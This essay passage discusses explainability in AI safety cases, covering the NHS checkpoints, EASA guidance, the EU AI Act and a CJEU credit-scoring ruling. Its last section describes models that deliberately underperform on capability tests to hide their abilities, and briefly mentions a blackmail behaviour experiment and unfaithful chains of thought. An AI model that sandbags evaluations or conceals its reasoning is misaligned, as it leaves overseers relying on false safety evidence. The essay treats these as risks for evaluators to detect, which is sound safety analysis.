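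A safety case doesn't always need an explanation. The MHRA points to BS/AAMI 34971:2023, a standard for medical AI under which a developer who can't fully explain a system should justify this and add suitable safeguards. This seems sensible because a weak explanation included only to fill a gap could give the reviewer false confidence.

### Five checkpoints for the NHS

England's National Health Service (NHS) already has safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. They were written for software that follows fixed rules. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposes adding explanations to the documents that these standards already require. Gigiu is a nurse and independent researcher, and the proposal is not NHS policy. It has five checkpoints:

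| Checkpoint | Explanation | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Finding hazards | Model explanations, such as feature rankings | Hazard log |
| Checking the design | Decision explanations and counterfactuals | Clinical risk management file |
| Clinical evaluation | Explanations that clinicians try out | Clinical evaluation report |
| Approval for release | Summary of the earlier findings | Clinical safety case |
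| Monitoring after release | Changes in explanations over time | Surveillance reports |

The proposal rests on a simulated example of a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A SHAP summary shows that the model relies heavily on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate. The safety team records this as a hazard because the model might miss patients with unusual symptoms. The developers then add data and retrain the model. The new SHAP results look more balanced, LIME explanations of single predictions agree with medical expectations, and both go into the safety case.

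The explanation first helps the team by giving them a specific danger to investigate, but it is much weaker evidence that the danger has gone. Suppose the original model misses 40 of every 100 sepsis patients with unusual symptoms. The retrained model could give more weight to lactate and still miss 40. The safety case needs the miss rate before and after retraining, and if that rate has fallen, the improved chart adds little.

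Monitoring explanations after release has a similar weakness. SHAP compares each patient with an average over other patients, so its results can change when the hospital admits different people, even if the model works as well as before. The model can also become less accurate while its feature ranking stays the same, for example if a new treatment changes what a high lactate level means. A change in the explanations is a reason to check the model's errors, but those checks are still needed when the ranking stays the same.

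Gigiu reasonably treats explanations as "corroborative rather than conclusive" evidence that should complement tests of performance, bias and safety. The proposal is less cautious about language models. It accepts summaries of the chain of thought as evidence of how a model reached its answer, although the hint tests showed that a chain of thought often leaves out something that changed the answer. Gigiu acknowledges that nobody has tried the framework in a working NHS service and recommends starting with lower-risk uses.

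### Explanations for certifiers and for pilots

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates explanations by who needs them and when. Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI, from March 2024, places explanations for developers, certifiers and accident investigators under AI assurance, next to the checks on how a model learned. These explanations are used in development and after operations. Explanations for pilots and other users during operation come under human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

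The separation makes sense because investigators and pilots need different evidence. An investigator has time to check an explanation, so she mainly needs it to be faithful and complete. The same explanation could distract a pilot from flying. Before approving an explanation for the cockpit, a regulator should therefore want simulator trials showing that pilots reject wrong advice more often with it than without it.

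EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 03 of its guidance for comments until 12 August. Earlier issues covered AI that assists people or works with them. The new one adds "advanced automation", in which the responsible person may be elsewhere or not present at all. When nobody is present, explanations can improve safety only before or after the flight.

In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA advises that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. It also warns that putting a person "in the loop" isn't enough. That person needs training, alerts, clear responsibilities and a way to override the system and recover from a failure, none of which an explanation alone provides.

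The concept paper is guidance, but the EU is preparing binding rules in response to the AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply directly to aircraft, but the EU has to take them into account when it writes aviation rules. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for this purpose. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the specifications are meant to produce systems that are "both technically reliable and operationally understandable", and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA is now working on rules for particular areas, including airports and advanced automation.

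### What the AI Act requires

For most other high-risk systems, the AI Act sets the duties itself. In 2026, the EU postponed many of these duties through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026, negotiating text of May 2026) amends both the AI Act and the EU's civil aviation regulation. It moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as many medical devices.

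| Article | What people receive | Who receives it | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Instructions, including the system's accuracy, limits and known risks | The organisation that uses the system | Safety |
| 14 | Means to understand, question and override the system | The people who oversee it | Safety, and protection of rights |
| 86 | The AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | The person affected | Contesting the decision |

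Article 13 mostly concerns the system as a whole. Developers must give organisations enough information to interpret its outputs and use them properly. If the system has tools for explaining single outputs, the instructions must describe them, but the article doesn't require a particular method such as SHAP.

This information could prevent harm without explaining any calculation. If the instructions for the pneumonia model had stated that every training patient received hospital care, a buyer would have had reason to doubt its scores for patients at home. The duty hasn't started, so nobody can compare accidents before and after it. The nearest evidence comes from experiments, which suggest that the information has to be specific. In the dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues, people who had only heard that shortcuts were possible still recommended the faulty model. Estate agents who studied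 plots of how a model worked made better choices about when to use it.

Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its outputs, ignore or reverse them, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The article's stated aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

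The evidence that explanations achieve this aim is mixed. Heatmaps helped factory workers overrule more wrong predictions, but radiologists who saw heatmaps overruled fewer. A developer could therefore supply an explanation tool to comply with Article 14 and make overseers worse at catching errors. A doctor may also know about automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too readily, and still not notice when she is doing so. A developer would get better evidence of effective oversight by giving overseers a realistic mixture of right and wrong outputs and measuring how many of each they accepted.

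Article 86 lets a person demand a clear and meaningful explanation from an organisation that bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most listed high-risk systems, but not a diagnostic tool that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device.

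The starting date for this right is less clear. Article 86 is outside the chapter on high-risk systems and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. But the right depends on a system being classed as high-risk, and the rules for that classification are among those postponed to December 2027, so people may be unable to use the right until then.

As a safety measure, Article 86 has two weaknesses. The explanation comes after the decision, so it can't protect the first person harmed. And people complain only about decisions they dislike. An asthmatic patient who is glad to be sent home probably won't ask for an explanation, even if the model has underestimated her danger. Complaints may still lead an organisation to find a fault that affects others. There is no experience yet to show how often explanations under Article 86 help people overturn wrong decisions.

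### The ruling on automated credit scores

People in the EU already have a related right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. When Ward and Habli wrote in 2020, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified this in February 2025 in case C-203/22.

A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated assessment, had judged the customer insufficiently creditworthy. The customer wanted to know how the agency had reached that result, but it resisted disclosing more, arguing partly that its method was a trade secret.

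The Court ruled that the agency must give a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. If the agency claims that some information is secret, it must show that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

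In effect, the Court asks for an explanation that is both faithful and understandable, which a good safety case also needs. A formula is faithful but useless to most customers, while a simple explanation that doesn't match the calculation wouldn't describe the principles the agency actually applied.

The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result. Such counterfactual explanations can help customers check the recorded facts, but they can also hide discrimination, as some did in Wachter and colleagues' example of law students. An authority that can inspect the whole model, or compare outcomes between groups, is more likely to discover the discrimination.

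This right exists to let people contest decisions, and any effect on safety is indirect. The ruling establishes what a company owes its customers, but it isn't evidence that the explanations improve decisions. The right can also work slowly. In this case, a dispute over a phone contract, the Austrian court sent its questions to the court in Luxembourg in 2022 and got an answer three years later.

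### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers and regulators are also considering safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes templates for these safety cases and sorts the possible evidence into seven families. Interpretability fits most naturally under "mechanistic" evidence. The other families include test results, expert judgement, mathematical proof and records from actual use.

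The framework therefore allows interpretability but doesn't depend on it. As a reason for caution, Lee and colleagues write that the inner workings of large neural networks "are not interpretable in causal or mechanistic terms". This is too strong for particular behaviours, since the blackmail experiment by Gurnee and colleagues gave evidence about the cause of one. But it is fair for a whole model, and showing that a model is safe in general requires much more than explaining one behaviour.

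Some proposals for frontier models rely instead on an inability argument. The developer claims that the model can't do something dangerous, such as carry out a serious cyberattack, and supports this with tests in which the model fails. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier template of this kind, by Goemans and colleagues, centred on tests of the model's abilities. Most of the argument in such a case doesn't depend on explanations.

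But an inability argument assumes that the model performed as well as it could in the tests, and a model that hides its abilities would fail them too. Interpretability could support the assumption by showing whether a model recognises a test or holds back, but the UK AI Security Institute's contest suggests that the tools aren't yet reliable enough for a reviewer to depend on. Training on correct answers did restore the hidden abilities in that contest, so a developer can strengthen an inability argument by training the model on the dangerous task in a secure setting and then testing it again.

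Lee and colleagues also point out that many organisations build products on a model that another company maintains and may change without notice. Jia and colleagues advise producing new explanations whenever a model changes, because the old ones may no longer describe the model. A hospital that uses an outside company's language model can follow that advice only if the company tells it about each change and gives it enough access to produce new explanations.
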